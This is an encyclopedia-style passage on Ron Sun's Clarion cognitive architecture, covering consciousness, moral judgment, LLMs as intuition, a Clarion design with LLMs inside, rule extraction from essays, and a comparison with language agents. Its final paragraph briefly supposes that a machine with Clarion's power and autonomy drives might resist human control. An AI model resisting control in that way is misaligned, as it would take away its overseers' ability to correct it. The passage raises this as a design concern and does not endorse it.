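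Sun's work with Andrew Coward partly answers this objection. In *Criteria for an Effective Theory of Consciousness* (2004), they argued that a theory of consciousness should have the same form as a theory in physics, with the kind of causal hierarchy that Sun later proposed for the social sciences. They applied this to access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning and speech, and to phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself. For both, they spelled out the causal relationships in the usual definitions and looked for matching ones in perception, memory and skill learning. This will satisfy readers who think an experience is whatever plays the right causal role, but the objection stands for Chalmers and others who deny that.

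### Moral judgment and human-like machines

Sun turned to ethics in *Moral Judgment, Human Motivation, and Neural Networks* (2013), which treated moral judgment as a product of human motives and largely implicit processes. In *Two Models of Moral Judgment* (2018), he and Sean Bretz tested this approach against a well-known theory that emotion and reason compete in moral dilemmas. According to that theory, most people refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save five others because the thought of pushing him triggers an emotional reaction that overrides the reasoning that more people would live.

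Bretz and Sun instead started from motives. In their model, the relative strengths of a person's drives shape the person's goal and then their judgment. Their simulations reproduced the data behind the emotion–reason theory and further findings. This supports their model, although a model with many drives also has many drive strengths to adjust, which was Vigo's complaint about Clarion in general.

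Both papers on morality are mainly about how people judge. Sun later applied the idea to machines in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* (January 2024), where he cited the 2018 paper and called motives "central to alignment with human intentions, values, and ethics". But an accurate model of human judgment would also reproduce human bias and selfishness, so a designer would still have to decide which judgments a machine should copy.

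In the opinion article *Potential of Full Human–Machine Symbiosis Through Truly Intelligent Cognitive Systems* (2020), Sun argued that a full partnership between people and machines would probably require machines with human-like motivation, emotion and personality as well as reasoning. He used Clarion to illustrate that such machines were possible. He later wrote that they might be easier for people to understand, might understand people, and could communicate with them through more than language.

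The article gave reasons to expect these benefits but did not test them with users. Since then, LLMs have enabled machines to converse fluently without human-like drives, while Clarion still could not converse in 2025. Machines therefore did not need such motives to communicate usefully, though motives may still matter for a deeper partnership.

### Language models as intuition

In the January 2024 paper, Sun listed what he saw as the basic shortcomings of LLMs, including limited abstract reasoning and planning, limited memory, a lack of autonomy, and unreliable output. He doubted that more data alone would fix them.

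That October, Sun's *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024) set out the argument in full. Sun pointed out that LLMs, like human intuition, work by association and similarity, pick up statistical patterns, often ignore strict rules and develop through repeated experience. He also listed "not conscious" among the self-evident characteristics of LLMs, which matches his view that intuition is implicit.

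He supported the comparison with experiments by other researchers. In one, an LLM, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable. In another, an LLM correctly answered 74.5% of questions about people's false beliefs, compared with 82.7% for humans.

Sun replied to critics who say that a system trained only on text has no contact with the world and so cannot have intuitions about it. He argued that people write about the world they live in, so their texts carry information about it. For example, a text-only model judged how similar colors were from their computer codes alone, and its judgments correlated with human ones at 0.6 to 0.9.

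Other critics say that LLMs only imitate intuition. Their objection resembles John Searle's argument about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Sun answered that such a person would be far too slow and clumsy to pass for a Chinese speaker. If billions of people worked together quickly enough to pass, he would say the group understood Chinese. More generally, he argued that a system showing a reasonably broad range of intuitive behavior probably has intuition.

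Sun then argues that minds also need explicit processes. Educated people can follow a rule of logic even when the conclusion seems wrong, and he thought the LLMs of 2024 could do this only to a limited extent. He called it an open question whether larger models would overcome this limit. He recalled that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had wrongly predicted that computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked intuition, and that Deep Blue later won through raw computing power.

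Even if LLMs mastered symbolic reasoning, Sun would want a separate symbolic system. People could follow and control its reasoning more easily, and it could monitor its own thinking and learn a new rule from one example.

### The limits of 2024 in light of 2026

Sun's claim about rigorous reasoning is now out of date, because AI systems write mathematical proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

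Sun (2025) had already addressed this kind of success in *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, which considered models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1. He argued that training can improve human intuition too, so that an experienced logician may reason correctly without conscious steps and a chess master may see a good move before analyzing it. Good performance alone therefore does not show that a model has more than intuition.

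This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Searle. If broad intuitive behavior is evidence of intuition, broad, careful, step-by-step reasoning should be evidence of explicit reasoning. A model that writes out its steps, finds an error and corrects it behaves much as Sun says explicit processes do. However, a model can also reach a correct answer without writing out any steps, which looks more like his trained logician. Performance cannot settle which description is right, but it shows that LLMs are no longer confined to the tasks Sun assigned to intuition in 2024.

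The use of Lean also gives his recommendation some support. A neural network proposes an argument and a symbolic program verifies it, which is one of the partnerships he had in mind. But Lean only checks the proof, whereas Clarion's explicit level can direct the thinking.

His complaint about reliability and his case for transparency have lasted better, because models still sometimes generate confident-sounding falsehoods, and the reasoning shown with an answer may not be what produced it.

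### Clarion with language models inside

In a September 2025 design, Sun built his proposed partnership into Clarion. Clarion's implicit level originally used small neural networks, which could not hold nearly as much intuitive knowledge as a person has. Sun considered using LLMs only for language, perception, movement or memory, but preferred to use them for all of Clarion's implicit processes. In his design, several LLMs replace the small networks, each trained further for its own task, and explicit processes remain at the level above.

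The two levels communicate in ordinary language. The explicit level sends a prompt to an LLM and uses the answer in its reasoning. Sun compares this to inner dialogue, drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that thought develops when people turn conversation inward.

In his main example, somebody in an unfamiliar house asks a Clarion agent for a knife:

1. The action subsystem has no rule that covers the request, so it prompts its LLM. The LLM does not know the house either and suggests thinking about the problem.
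2. The action subsystem passes the goal and the situation to the reasoning subsystem through working memory, a temporary store.
3. The reasoning subsystem has no explicit knowledge of the house, but its LLM suggests trying the kitchen, because knives are usually there.
4. The agent goes to the kitchen and repeats the process to narrow down the search.
5. When it delivers the knife, it receives an internal reward that depends on how well the result satisfies its drives, such as the drive for achievement.

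The reward then adjusts the action subsystem's LLM, and Clarion extracts explicit rules from what the LLM has learned. If an attempt fails, another LLM reviews what went wrong, and the agent tries again.

Sun gives a detailed specification but reports no experiment with the new design. He relies on the earlier tests of Clarion to support its psychological realism. But those tests used the small networks, and replacing those networks could change how the model learns and what mistakes it makes. The new version would have to repeat tasks such as the minefield before anyone could say it still behaves like a person.

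The design also makes the levels less distinct. An LLM may combine their conclusions, and Sun allows the system to get explicit rules by prompting an LLM for them. Such a rule would be easy to read, but it might not describe how the LLM makes its choices.

His January 2024 paper includes one small demonstration of guidance. An LLM failed to explain how to plant four trees at equal distances from each other in three-dimensional space. When the prompt added that there was a simple solution and asked for fewer than 30 words, the LLM correctly placed the trees at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. Sun saw this as a sign that explicit processes can help an LLM solve problems. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single puzzle and the hint did not come from a symbolic program.

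### Extracting rules about personality

In *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, Killian and Sun (2025) tested one part of the plan, learning explicit rules from a language network. They tried to predict personality from writing. Despite the title, they used SBERT, a smaller language model that they said was not an LLM, as a first step towards larger ones.

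The study used 2,467 essays in which people wrote down their thoughts as they came. Each essay had a high or low label for each of five personality traits, but the study used only the label for openness to experience. SBERT turned each essay into a list of 768 numbers, and a small neural network used them to predict the openness label.

To find rules, the researchers took essays the network had classified correctly and hid a few words at a time. If hiding a phrase made the network's error much larger, the phrase had mattered to the prediction. In a made-up example, hiding a phrase lowers the probability the network gives the correct label from 0.8 to 0.6. The error, measured as the negative natural logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.22 to 0.51. The phrases that increased the error most when hidden became rules, such as "an essay containing something like this suggests low openness".

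A rule applied to an essay that contained a sufficiently similar phrase. The researchers deleted rules that were right less than 65% of the time and, in one version, widened rules by leaving out a word. When the rules had done better than the network on the training essays, they overrode it. The *Proceedings of ICCM 2025*, which Hough and Sibert edited, contain three examples of the results:

| Version | Correct, network alone | Correct, with rules | Share of essays covered by rules |
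|---|---|---|---|
| First | 311 of 494 (63.0%) | 315 of 494 (63.8%) | 17% |
| Second | 294 of 494 (59.5%) | 298 of 494 (60.3%) | 22% |
| Third, with widened rules | 154 of 247 (62.3%) | 156 of 247 (63.2%) | 47% |

The rules gained two to four essays each time, which could easily be chance. The researchers also chose these examples because the rules had helped, and described them only as illustrations. They gave more importance to explanation, since a rule identifies a phrase that readers can examine. But the rules covered fewer than half of the essays in every version.

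### Which of Clarion's ideas do current agents lack?

Engineers now add memory, planning and tools to LLMs to make agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared such systems with ten older architectures, including Clarion. They found agents that learn what to remember, recover from errors and revise their plans, so several gaps on Sun's 2024 list have narrowed.

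Clarion's two-way learning already has a close counterpart in a system called SCALAR, where explicit descriptions of a skill guide what the agent learns, and its experience then corrects the descriptions. Fan and Lan thought SCALAR still lacked a dependable way, across many kinds of task, to tell when a practiced skill applies, use it efficiently, and return to deliberate planning if it fails. Another system, GraSP, does much of this. It estimates its confidence in a set of skills, checks each step, attempts repairs, and makes a new plan if the repairs fail. Fan and Lan therefore removed skill management from their list of open problems.

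The remaining work is to combine these abilities and show that they work across different tasks. This gap is much narrower than the one Sun described in 2024. The ratings are provisional, and Fan and Lan did not claim that independent reviewers would agree on them.

Their summary of Clarion covers its two levels and the learning between them, but not its drives. The comparison therefore addresses motives least of all the parts of Sun's proposal, though he considers them at least as important as the two levels.

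They are also the closest his recent papers come to AI safety. Neither his two 2024 papers on LLMs nor his 2025 design paper takes a position on regulation or on catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The papers do say that human-like motives would make AI more autonomous, easier for people to understand and better aligned with human values. But Clarion's drives include power and autonomy as well as affiliation and deference. A machine with all of them might resist the human control that Sun also wants, and he does not explain how a designer should balance these drives to prevent this.
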